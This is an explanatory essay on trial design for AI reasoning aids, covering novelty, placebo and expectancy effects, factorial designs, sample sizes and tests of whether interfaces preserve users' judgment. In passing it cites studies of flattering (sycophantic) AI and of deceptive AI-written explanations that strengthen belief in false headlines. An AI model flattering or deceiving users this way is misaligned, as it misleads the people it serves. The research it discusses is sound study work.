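### Design choices for a longer test

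A familiarisation period lets people learn to use the tool before the first scored test. Long and colleagues' figure suggests four or five sessions for a fairly complicated tool, while the argument checker might need only two. Researchers should fix the number in advance and assign people to groups before the period starts. Anyone who gives up during it still counts as a member of their group, because excluding the unhappiest users would make a frustrating tool's results look better. A test in the first session is also worth keeping if buyers want to know how much learning the tool requires.

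The treatment and control groups need tools that are equally new to them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. The three AI groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks, so comparing the flattering AI with the neutral one holds novelty roughly constant. The fourth group only filled in surveys at the start and end, so any difference between it and the AI groups could come from the AI's novelty or from spending 12 sessions writing about personal problems.

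Researchers who test people repeatedly need parallel forms, which are versions of a test with different items but equal difficulty. With three forms of the 20-item argument test, they could score participants in weeks 1, 3 and 6 without anyone seeing an item twice. Forms are never perfectly equal, so a third of each group should start with each form and then rotate through the others. Otherwise, an unusually easy form in week 1 could push the assistant's users close to full marks and make the assistant's benefit look smaller than it was.

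If every participant is tested both with and without the assistant, half should start with it and half without it. This cancels out practice effects that are equal in either order, but not effects that carry over from the assisted session to the unassisted one. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help lowered people's performance once the help was removed. Suppose the assistant's true benefit is 1.2 points, and having used it first lowers a person's later unassisted score by 0.6. The measured benefit is then 1.8 points in the half who start with the assistant and 1.2 in the other half, so the average of 1.5 is too high. If people instead learn to ask the assistant's questions themselves, their later unassisted scores rise and the average is too low.

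A statistical test can miss order effects large enough to matter. Fryer and colleagues found no significant effect of order, but their figures for the first chatbot task imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6 points on the six-point scale. That range includes effects that may be at least as large as the drop in interest they were studying. Researchers who suspect carry-over can compare the two halves of the sample in the first session only, before anyone switches, but they lose much of the precision for which they chose the design.

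A follow-up several weeks later shows whether the benefit has stabilized. The early acceleration lasted about two weeks in He and colleagues' study, and the gap in engagement was still closing after four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so no standard duration will suit every tool. Some effects appear too slowly for any ordinary trial to detect. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study of 26,000 students in which AI's harm to learning took two years to appear.

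Longer studies lose more people, and METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments to improve compliance among its developers. A short study that most participants complete may be better than a long one that only enthusiasts finish. But long studies needn't lose many people, since Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks. Researchers can pay participants for completing the final test whether or not they kept using the tool, and ask those who stopped using it to take the test anyway.

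### A worked example

Suppose researchers test the argument checker for six weeks, and its users outscore a group with no tool by 2.0 points in week 1, 1.2 in week 3 and 1.1 in week 6. The benefit falls mostly by week 3 and then seems to settle at just over 1 point, as we would expect if novelty were fading. A developer who stopped after week 1 would have reported nearly twice the later benefit.

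To find out whether novelty is responsible, the researchers need a third group with an equally new and equally convincing sham, such as the version that asks only what the passage says. The table shows two results they might get:

| Average items correct | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Real assistant | 14.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Sham, if its early benefit also fades | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
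| Sham, if its benefit is steady | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

The group with no tool improves by 0.4 points through practice. Suppose the sham's lead over that group drops from 1.0 to 0.1 points, while the real assistant stays 1.0 point ahead of the sham throughout. The benefit that fades then comes from something the two assistants share, and the real assistant's questions about assumptions add a steady 1.0 point. Novelty is a good explanation for the fade, but the two assistants also share any other expectancy or demand effects that weaken with use.

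If the sham's benefit stays steady while the real assistant's lead over it shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.8, the novelty of having an assistant can't explain the drop, and the benefit that faded was specific to the real assistant's questions. Users may have become bored with those questions and started skipping them. Researchers could check the chat logs for this.

The change in the lead can be calculated directly by subtracting the sham group's change from the real group's, a method called difference-in-differences, which Sadeghi and colleagues also build on. From week 1 to week 6 it gives

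sham's benefit fades: (13.5 − 14.0) − (12.5 − 13.0) = 0

sham's benefit is steady: (13.5 − 14.0) − (12.7 − 12.3) = −0.9

These changes are harder to measure than the gaps themselves. With 100 people per group, a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.6 between a person's scores on two tests, each change has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The researchers could barely distinguish a fall of 0.9 from no change, and they couldn't tell whether the benefit had levelled off between weeks 3 and 6.

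The researchers could also give some of the no-tool group the assistant for the first time in week 6. If these people gain 2.0 points in their first session with it, while experienced users gain 1.1 on the same test in the same week, practice on the test and differences between forms can't explain the decline. Dropout could still explain it if the experienced users who benefited most had already left, so the researchers should check whether those who left had gained more in week 1 than those who stayed.

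## Separating the tool's effect from the expectation in the analysis

A trial that compares the argument checker with a sham shows what the checker's questions add when everyone reads the same description, but not how much the description contributed or whether the questions help more when people have been promised a benefit. To find out, researchers can assign the tool and the description separately. This is a factorial design, in which each group gets one combination of two or more factors.

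For the argument checker, chance decides who gets the real assistant and who gets the sham. It also decides who reads a neutral description ("This assistant will ask you questions about each argument") and who reads a promising one ("People who use this assistant find more flaws"). A fifth group has no tool. Suppose the researchers use a harder version of the 20-item test, on which scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. These averages are invented:

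| | Neutral description | Promising description |
|---|---|---|
| Real assistant | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Sham assistant | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| No tool | 10.0 (no description) | |

### Splitting a gain of two points

A developer who compared only the promoted assistant with no tool would report a gain of 2.0 points. With all five groups, the researchers can split it:

having any tool: 10.2 − 10.0 = 0.2

the promise: 10.8 − 10.2 = 0.6

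the questions about assumptions: 12.0 − 10.8 = 1.2

This calculation adds the promise first and the questions second. If the questions come first, they add 11.2 − 10.2 = 1.0 and the promise adds 12.0 − 11.2 = 0.8. Both versions add up to 2.0, and neither is more correct. They differ because the questions and the promise interact, together adding 0.2 points more than the sum of what each adds alone.

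Researchers can avoid choosing an order by reporting the interaction separately (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2) or by averaging. On average, the questions add 1.1 points across the two descriptions, and the promise adds 0.7 across the two assistants. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues trace these averages, called main effects, to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s (*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, 2026). Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the questions' effects under the two descriptions, which would be 0.1 here instead of 0.2, so researchers should say which definition they use.

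The 0.6 points measure the effect of the promise and don't include every effect of expectation. People who read the neutral description still know they have an AI assistant, and many will expect it to help. Any benefit from that belief is included in the 0.2 points for having any tool, along with the effects of extra time and novelty. Some of the promise's effect could also come from demand, where participants act as they think the researchers want.

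Averages can mislead when the interaction is large. In Walwyn and colleagues' example, a trial tested two kinds of text message for smokers. A month later, about 41% of those who got neither kind had stopped smoking, compared with 43% of those who got either kind alone and 31% of those who got both. On average, each kind seems to have lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, although the rate was slightly higher with either kind alone than with neither.

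Morabito and colleagues also crossed real and described quality, pairing each language model with three descriptions and assigning nine people to each pair. But they analysed whether the description oversold or undersold the model, which depends partly on the model itself. The weakest model in each family can't be undersold and the strongest can't be oversold, so real quality and overselling have a correlation of −0.67 in their analysis, which makes the standard errors about a third larger than if the two were uncorrelated. They could have avoided this by analysing which description people saw, since they had assigned it independently of the model.

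### The balanced placebo design

*Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) describes a similar experiment long used in drug and alcohol research, the balanced placebo design. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo. Half of each group is told the truth about what they got, and the other half is told the opposite. Researchers can then measure the drug's effect without belief in people who got the drug but thought it was a placebo, and the effect of belief alone in people who got a placebo but thought it was the drug.

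Two such experiments suggest that these effects don't simply add together. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) gave 48 volunteers painful injections in the jaw, with or without a painkiller. The painkiller's effect when given openly was 13% smaller than the sum of its effect when hidden and the placebo effect (p = 0.049). In *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016) tested hydroxyzine, a drug that causes drowsiness, with 480 volunteers. Its total effect on drowsiness was instead 41% larger than the sum of the drug and placebo effects.

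Lund and colleagues suggest that a ceiling may have contributed to their result, since a painkiller and a placebo can't both remove the same pain. The argument test has a ceiling too. Someone who would get 19 of the 20 items right alone has only one point left to gain, so the tool's questions and the promise that it will help can't each add a point.

Hammami and colleagues argue that an interaction like theirs may bias ordinary placebo-controlled trials. In their data, the ordinary comparison gave a drug effect of 69.2 units and the balanced design gave 58.3. The intervals around these estimates are so wide that the difference could easily be due to chance. Both experiments also measured what people said they felt, so they are weak evidence about how belief and a working tool combine on a scored test.

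The design depends on people believing what they are told, which is difficult when they can feel the treatment working. Lyvers and Maltzman (1991), in *The balanced placebo design*, gave 80 people either tonic water or enough vodka and tonic to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Those who had vodka but were told it was tonic realised they had been drinking alcohol. Lyvers and Maltzman concluded that the design can't separate alcohol's effects from those of the instructions at doses large enough to affect behaviour. In *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design*, researchers reduced such doubts by telling people that a second drug, actually a sham, was making them feel drunk. Hammami and colleagues had less trouble with a small dose of hydroxyzine. Of the 129 people they could ask about false or true labels, 91% said they had believed the label when they took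 the capsule.

A good argument checker has the same problem as the vodka. If its questions keep exposing flaws, people will soon expect more from it than the neutral description suggested, and users of the sham may stop believing the promise. The descriptions then create different expectations only at the start. Researchers can check for this by asking about expectations again halfway through the test, in all four groups with an assistant.

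The other limit is ethical, because the balanced placebo design deceives people in two of its four groups (*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*). *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* left out the group that would have drunk alcohol without being told. The researchers considered the other three groups enough to separate the two effects, but they couldn't estimate the interaction between them. *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) describes a version of the design for vaccines and suggests that such trials are rare because people who wrongly think they are protected may take more risks.

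The argument checker's version needs less deception. The neutral description is true of both assistants. If earlier evidence supports the promise for the real assistant, only people who get the sham with the promise read something false. If the researchers can't justify deceiving that group, they can drop it and keep the neutral comparison, which gives the 1.0-point difference.

### How many people the design needs

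The number of people needed depends on which difference the researchers want to detect. For two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) gives a formula that amounts to

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

For a difference of 1.0 points, this is 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 1, or about 250 people in each group. The five groups would need about 1,250 people.

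Detecting the interaction takes 50 times as many people as detecting the 1.0-point difference, or about 12,500 in each of the four groups. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so the uncertainty in all four averages adds up, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows. This doubles the variance and therefore the required sample. The interaction is also only a fifth as large as the 1.0-point difference, which multiplies the required sample by 25. Detecting the 0.2-point difference for having any tool would take about 6,300 people per group, because that comparison involves only two averages.

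With 250 people per group, the interaction of 0.2 would have a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 1.2, so the researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the promise makes the questions more effective. The crossed brain-training trial by Parong and colleagues had the same weakness. *Effects of Ginger and Expectations on Symptoms of Nausea* was a balanced placebo study whose researchers acknowledge that they could detect only a large effect.

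Main effects need fewer people because every participant with an assistant contributes to both estimates. About 104 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect the questions' average effect of 1.1 points. People have disagreed since 1935 about whether this makes factorial designs a good idea. That year, the statistician Jerzy Neyman called interactions "practically undetectable" and warned that main effects could mislead if interactions existed. Yates replied that researchers can detect interactions only by running factorial experiments, and can build up evidence over several of them. One study of the argument checker can estimate the average effects, but it wouldn't justify claiming that the tool works equally well however people describe it.

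Walwyn and colleagues cite work showing that testing for an interaction first, and ignoring it if it isn't significant, gives biased estimates even if there is no interaction. They endorse the advice, from an extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline, to publish the estimated interaction and its precision whatever the result. SPIRIT, the corresponding guideline for trial protocols, recommends naming the main comparison in advance when there are more than two groups. With five groups there are ten possible pairs, and one of them may show a large difference by chance.

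A small pilot study can't estimate the expected difference precisely enough. With 20 people per group, an estimate of 1.0 points would have an interval from about −1.5 to 3.5. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting from the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended, then allowing for people it helps less or not at all. For direct interventions, the paper's default is to divide that effect by four. If the questions could help an attentive user by 2 points, the average effect to plan for would be 0.5 points, which requires about 1,000 people per group. Dividing by four is a rule of thumb, but it is useful for checking whether a developer's expected effect is too optimistic.

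Demand effects are a known source of bias, and one of average size (g = 0.21) would be 0.84 points on this test. That is more than the promise adds in the sham group and most of what the questions add under the neutral description. If demand raised scores only among users of the real assistant, researchers could easily mistake it for the questions' effect in a study large enough to detect that effect.

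### Why adjusting for expectations doesn't remove the bias

If users of the real assistant expect more than users of the sham, researchers often ask everyone what they expect and adjust for the answers statistically. *Perceptions of Brain Training* proposes estimating the contribution of expectations and removing it from the results. Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring expectations as an alternative to hiding which model people are using. The adjustment compares people in the two groups who gave the same answer. It would work if the answers captured expectation perfectly, the tool hadn't affected the answers, and nothing else linked the answers to performance, but none of these conditions is likely to hold.

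Expectations are hard to measure. Suppose a difference in expectations adds 0.6 points to the real assistant's apparent benefit, and that 60% of the variation in people's answers within each group reflects real differences in expectation and the rest is noise. Adjusting for those answers then removes only 60% of the bias and leaves 0.24 points. Parong and colleagues add that people may not report every expectation that matters, since placebos can relieve pain in people who don't report expecting relief. Under SPIRIT's *Methods*, researchers should report the reliability and validity of their questionnaires where these are known, but they usually aren't known for a home-made question about AI.

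The tool can also change people's answers about how much they expect to improve. In *The early effects of external and internal strategies on working memory updating*, people who had been taught a memory strategy expected more improvement than an active control group did. The researchers think this was because the first group had just been shown the strategy. Someone who has completed a practice item with the real argument checker may likewise expect more because its question was useful. If that confidence leads the person to work harder, the resulting benefit comes from the tool, but adjusting for expectation removes it from the estimated effect.

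Finally, expectation and performance share causes. People who are good at finding flaws expect high scores and get them, with or without an assistant. Suppose the practice item leads everyone with the real assistant to expect one more item right, but the higher expectation doesn't affect their scores. When the analysis compares two people who both expect 13, the one with the real assistant would have expected only 12 with the sham. If people who naturally expect one more item right score 0.3 points higher, adjusting for expectation makes the analysis underestimate the assistant's effect by 0.3 points, a bias the unadjusted comparison doesn't have.

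Belief can also result from the outcome, as with late guesses about who had the sham. *Expectancy in double-blind placebo-controlled trials* reanalysed a trial of two drugs for alcohol dependence. The drugs did no better than placebo, but patients who thought they were taking a drug did better than those who didn't. Doing well may have led them to think so.

Adjusting for scores on a test taken before people are assigned to groups is safe and usually makes the comparison more precise. The same is true of adjusting for expectations recorded before assignment, but this can't account for differences in expectations that arise later. Researchers should publish each group's expectations and the unadjusted result, then add the adjusted result as a secondary analysis. Agreement between the two results is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that expectations had no effect.

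### What mediation analysis assumes

Mediation analysis tries to divide a tool's effect into a part that works through expectation and a part that doesn't. *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding* (2026) uses definitions that carry over to the argument checker:

- The natural direct effect is the gain from switching from the sham to the real assistant while each person keeps the expectations they would have had with the sham.
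- The natural indirect effect is the gain from then raising those expectations to the level the real assistant would have produced.

Suppose people given the sham expect what the neutral description would lead them to expect, and people given the real assistant expect what the promising description would. In the invented example, the direct effect is the tool's effect under neutral expectations, 11.2 − 10.2 = 1.0. The indirect effect is the effect of raising expectations among people using the real assistant, 12.0 − 11.2 = 0.8, so it includes the interaction between tool and expectation.

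Nobody can observe a person using the real assistant with exactly the expectations the sham would have given them, so the analysis has to estimate that score from other people. It requires four assumptions about causes the researchers haven't measured:

1. No such cause affects both the assigned tool and the score.
2. No such cause affects both the assigned tool and the expectation.
3. No such cause affects both the expectation and the score.
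4. The tool doesn't change anything that in turn affects both the expectation and the score.

Random assignment satisfies the first two assumptions, but not the others. Ability and enthusiasm probably violate the third. An easy success on the practice item could violate the fourth, because the tool made that success more likely and the success affects both confidence and effort.

*Proximal Reconciliation* deals with a harder case, where two trials of a hormone drug had conflicting results and nobody recorded whether patients had worked out what they were taking. The analysis uses indirect signs that they had, such as reactions at the injection site and later prescriptions. But this adds assumptions about how those signs are related, for example that the drug affects prescriptions only because patients work out what they are taking.

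Randomly assigning the tool's description is better than relying on mediation analysis, because who reads the promise of better reasoning then depends on chance. This measures the effect of one particular description rather than expectation in general, but buyers will also see a description, and researchers can repeat the test with a different one.

Even an analysis that perfectly separates the tool's effect from the expectation may not predict the tool's benefit in ordinary use. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) points out that people in a blinded trial don't know whether they are protected, so they may behave differently from people who know. Similarly, people who know they may have the sham assistant may behave differently from people who know they have the real one.

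### Analysing everyone as assigned

Researchers should count people in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the assistant, disbelieved the description or stopped early. This is usually called an intention-to-treat analysis.

Suppose the real assistant is useless and both groups average 10.2 points. A fifth of the people with the real assistant find its questions tiring and stop answering them. These people average 8.2, as they would have with any tool. If the researchers exclude them for not having used the assistant properly, the average of the rest is

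(10.2 − 0.2 × 8.2) / 0.8 = 10.7

and the useless assistant appears to add half a point. The sham group still contains its own weaker members, because its easier questions gave them no reason to stop.

Excluding people who didn't believe the promise can also bias the comparison. Sceptics may be better at finding flaws in arguments, and a promising description gives them more to object to than a neutral one does, so more of them may be excluded from the group that read it. Answers to belief questions are useful for reporting how well the descriptions worked, but not for deciding whose scores to count.

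Analyzing participants by assigned group can understate the assistant's effect on people who use it as intended. This analysis is appropriate for a university deciding whether to buy the assistant, since some of its students will ignore it too. Researchers can report the effect on committed users separately, with a warning that these users chose to persist. People who miss the final test are harder to handle because they have no score. The researchers can at least show how the result would change if everyone missing from the real group had scored badly and everyone missing from the sham group had scored well.

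### Showing that a placebo effect is too small to matter

Developers sometimes want to claim that their tool's benefit owes nothing to belief. A non-significant difference isn't enough to support this, so they need an equivalence test, which has three steps:

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest effect that would matter, for example half a point in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out an effect of +0.5 or more, and separately whether they rule out an effect of −0.5 or less.
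3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the standard deviation is 4 and the promise has no true effect, the test needs about 1,100 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible. The factorial design needs about 550 per group, because the researchers can average the promise's effect over both assistants. A limit of 1.5 points could require far fewer people, but then a promise that added more than the questions do could count as negligible.

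von Felten and colleagues predicted that the description of their "AI" mouse would make no difference to three measures of performance. An equivalence test could have told them more than the non-significant differences they found. Judging by their published figures, the 90% interval for the gain in pointing performance with the wrist sensor runs from roughly −1% to 3% of the score with the plain mouse. If they had decided in advance that anything under 5% was negligible, they could have claimed equivalence for that comparison. With a limit of 2% they couldn't. Choosing the limit now would prove little, because anyone can pick one that the interval happens to satisfy.

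### How large an expectancy effect would explain the result

Many published trials of reasoning aids have no sham, and no analysis can add one afterwards. *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials* (Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz, 2026) shows that if everyone knows their condition, a trial can estimate the treatment's effect among people who know, but without further assumptions the data place no limits on its effect among people who don't.

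Assumptions can narrow the range. If knowing about the assistant can only help its users, and knowing they lack it can only discourage the control group, then the assistant could add at most 2.0 points under blinding. But the first assumption may be wrong. Amador and colleagues mention that people who feel protected sometimes take less care, and users who trust an assistant may check less. In that case the open trial would underestimate the assistant's effect.

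A reader can instead work backwards and ask how large an expectancy effect would have to be to explain the result. Suppose an open trial with 250 people per group finds the gain of 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.7. Subtracting different assumed effects gives:

| Assumed expectancy effect | In points | Gain that remains | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
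| 0.15 standard deviations, the promise's effect in the invented sham groups | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| 0.21 standard deviations, an average demand effect | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| 0.33 standard deviations | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 to 1.4 |
| 0.50 standard deviations | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 |

An expectancy effect of about a third of a standard deviation would make the result compatible with no benefit, and one of half a standard deviation would explain the whole gain. The assumed effect has to include both disappointment in the control group and optimism among the tool's users, so an effect of 1.3 points could be 0.8 from one and 0.5 from the other. Some of the gain left after subtracting the expectancy effect could come from extra time and other features of having any tool.

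The table doesn't show which assumed expectancy effect is correct, so it doesn't justify publishing any one row's remainder as the tool's real effect. The intervals treat the assumed effect as exactly known, and subtraction ignores any interaction between belief and the tool. The calculation is more useful for comparing a result with the expectancy effects that are plausible in its setting. For example, an expectancy effect of a third of a standard deviation is less plausible for anonymous participants taking a scored test than for ratings that the developer collected in person.

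A large sample can make chance a very unlikely explanation for a small gain, but it doesn't rule out expectancy. If a trial with 5,000 people per group finds an average gain of 0.4 points, the confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. An expectancy effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would still account for the whole gain, and few trials without a sham could rule out an effect of that size.

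## Judging a claim that an interface preserves judgment

A judgment-preserving interface helps people while leaving intact their ability to reach, check and withhold conclusions themselves. Some developers say that their interface does this. A gain of 2.0 points with the tool open can't establish that claim, even in a trial that rules out expectancy effects, because people can score higher by accepting good suggestions without checking them.

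### Five parts of the claim

The claim makes at least five predictions, and a tool can meet some of them and fail others.

| Part of the claim | How to test it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People are at least as accurate with the tool | Score the same items with and without it | Users get fewer items right than people working alone |
| They are at least as accurate after losing it | Give an unaided test with new items | Former users score lower than people who never had it |
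| They reject wrong advice | Plant errors in the tool's advice on some items | On those items, users do worse than people working alone |
| They say "I don't know" when they don't know | Include items that hardly anyone can answer, and let people decline | Users decline less often without getting more right |
| Their confidence tracks their accuracy | Ask for the chance that each answer is correct | Overconfidence rises, or confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well |

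The comparison is always with people working alone, because a new interface can outperform an ordinary chatbot on all five and still leave its users with worse judgment than they would have had without AI.

A claim that an interface preserves judgment means that any loss is too small to matter. Researchers can support this claim with a non-inferiority test, which works like an equivalence test but only has to rule out a loss. The whole 95% confidence interval must lie above the largest loss they would tolerate. On the original 20-item argument test, scores have a standard deviation of 3. If researchers would tolerate a loss of 1 point, they would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of success when there is no true loss.

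An interface can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If it makes people suspicious of everything, they will reject more wrong advice, but they will reject right advice too, so researchers should report the two separately. Similarly, someone who declines every question never gives a wrong answer. One remedy is to award a point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer and give nothing for "I don't know". A person with a chance *p* of being right then earns, on average,

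*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points by answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 50%, so people who want a high score should decline whenever they are more likely to be wrong than right.

The argument checker asks questions rather than giving verdicts, so it would mislead people by asking a question that points to the wrong flaw. Researchers could plant such questions on five of the 20 items, then compare how often people using the checker and people working alone choose the option that the question points to.

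A rating such as "I thought critically" can't settle any of the five parts. People may think hard about a wrong suggestion and still accept it, and they can't report an error they didn't notice. Expectancy and demand effects can also raise such ratings.

### Interfaces that ask questions or delay the answer

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of nearly the same idea as the argument checker. In the study, 204 people judged whether statements were logically valid. An AI that was always correct explained the logic, turned its explanation into a question, or gave no feedback. People judged most accurately with the questions. According to MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the gain was on logically flawed statements, and the questions also made people want more information before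 deciding.

The questions and explanations both came from an AI, so the AI label alone probably doesn't explain why questions worked better, though people may still have expected more from one format than the other. General suspicion could also explain the result, because someone who calls every statement flawed gets all the flawed ones right. To rule this out, evaluators also need to check accuracy on valid statements.

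Because the AI was always correct, the study can't show whether people would resist a misleading question. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI-written explanations strengthened belief in false headlines more than incorrect AI labels alone did. A misleading question might have a similar effect.

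In the experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), some of the AI's advice was wrong. The analysis covered 199 people who looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some versions showed its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others added a cognitive forcing function, a step intended to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Depending on the version, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

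| Right ingredient chosen | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps roughly halved the damage from wrong advice, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The forcing steps therefore did not preserve judgment when the advice was wrong, though they were a clear improvement on explanations alone. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient less often with a forcing step (about 67% of the time) than with explanations alone (about 72%).

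All the versions with AI used the same simulated assistant, so its basic reputation was the same for everyone. But each person tried two designs and could compare them, and the researchers measured trust only after people had used each design. People who trusted the AI more also followed its wrong suggestions more often. A slow or awkward interface might therefore reduce reliance by making the AI seem less impressive, without making anyone think harder. People who had to click to see a suggestion could also avoid wrong advice by not clicking.

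*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) later examined what people learn from such interfaces. Every design it tested improved decisions while the AI was available, but some led to less learning than the researchers had expected. One possible reason they give is that people engaged more deeply with information they thought came from human experts than with the same information from an AI. A study can create this expectancy effect by accident if it labels two conditions differently.

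*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. Compared with ordinary explanations, they improved people's own decision-making skills without making decisions less accurate. This is encouraging evidence about unaided ability, but because both groups had AI explanations, it doesn't show that people learned as much as they would have by practising alone.

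### When people rate their own critical thinking

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people found an AI more helpful when it explained its recommendations, and they got more answers right (74%, against 68% without explanations). In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, however, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen a worse design.

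Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured perceived critical thinking and the ability to spot errors. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, much as the argument checker asks people to do with arguments. Another group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

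People's ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.61), but their behaviour differed more. The group that was asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often and the "what if" group accepted it most often, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the "what if" question could instead have made people slightly more likely to accept flawed work.

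A separate set of interviews suggests that a study's format can easily change such ratings. Twelve people tried the control version and both kinds of question, so they could compare the versions and see which ones were supposed to make them think. None of them said that the control version best supported critical thinking. In the main experiment, each person saw only one version, and the control group did not rate its critical thinking reliably lower than the other groups did.

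Uneven dropout is a further reason for caution about the main result. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in turn, so the groups should have started at almost the same size. Sixty people finished in the control group but only 45 in the assumptions group, which implies that about a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. If the questions drove away people less willing to make an effort, those who stayed would have found more errors anyway.

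The second reason is that two analyses contradict each other. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In an analysis that adjusts for tasks and individual differences, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The adjusted analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups and shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where raw accuracy was lower. The researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback in that analysis. If they did, the adjusted result supports the question about assumptions; otherwise, it counts against the question.

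In either case, the experiment can't establish that judgment was preserved, because everyone had the AI's plan and draft. Researchers would need to include a group that did the same tasks alone, then test everyone without AI.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People can fail to reject wrong advice because they never consider withholding an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI or were shown its answer automatically. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

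In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI had three prepared answers for each question, 18 in all, and only one or two of them are correct under the researchers' answer key. This helps to explain the 9.2%, since someone who copied every answer would be right about 6% to 11% of the time.

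In the experiment that measured confidence, which had no money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. If we treat the ratings as rough probabilities, overconfidence rose from about 2 points to 66.

Whether expectation explains the result depends on the claim. If the claim is that access to a bad AI adviser leads people to give wrong answers, expectation is part of the mechanism. People trusted the AI because they expected it to know the answers. They will bring the same expectation to any AI tool at home or at work, so subtracting its effect would underestimate the harm.

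A claim that AI is unusually good at suppressing doubt requires a separate test of expectations about AI, because any ready answer might have the same effect. No group saw the same wrong answers with a different label, such as "another participant's answer". If people declined 3% of the time under either label, seeing an answer would be enough to explain the drop. If they declined 25% of the time when the answer was labelled as another participant's, most of the effect would come from beliefs about AI.

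Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and someone who has had good answers from chatbots can reasonably trust one about a film. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people fail to notice when an AI is unreliable, but weaker evidence that they have stopped noticing their own ignorance.

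Demand is another possible explanation, since people who see a button for AI help may think the researchers want them to use it. Financial stakes provide a partial check. In three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first of these experiments that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes, so a wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

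The groups without AI also judged poorly when to decline a question. In the first experiment with stakes, people without AI lost an average of about 1.2 cents per question, and those with AI lost about 6.4 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. An evaluator should therefore compare a tool's users with people working alone, but shouldn't assume that people working alone decline as often as they should.

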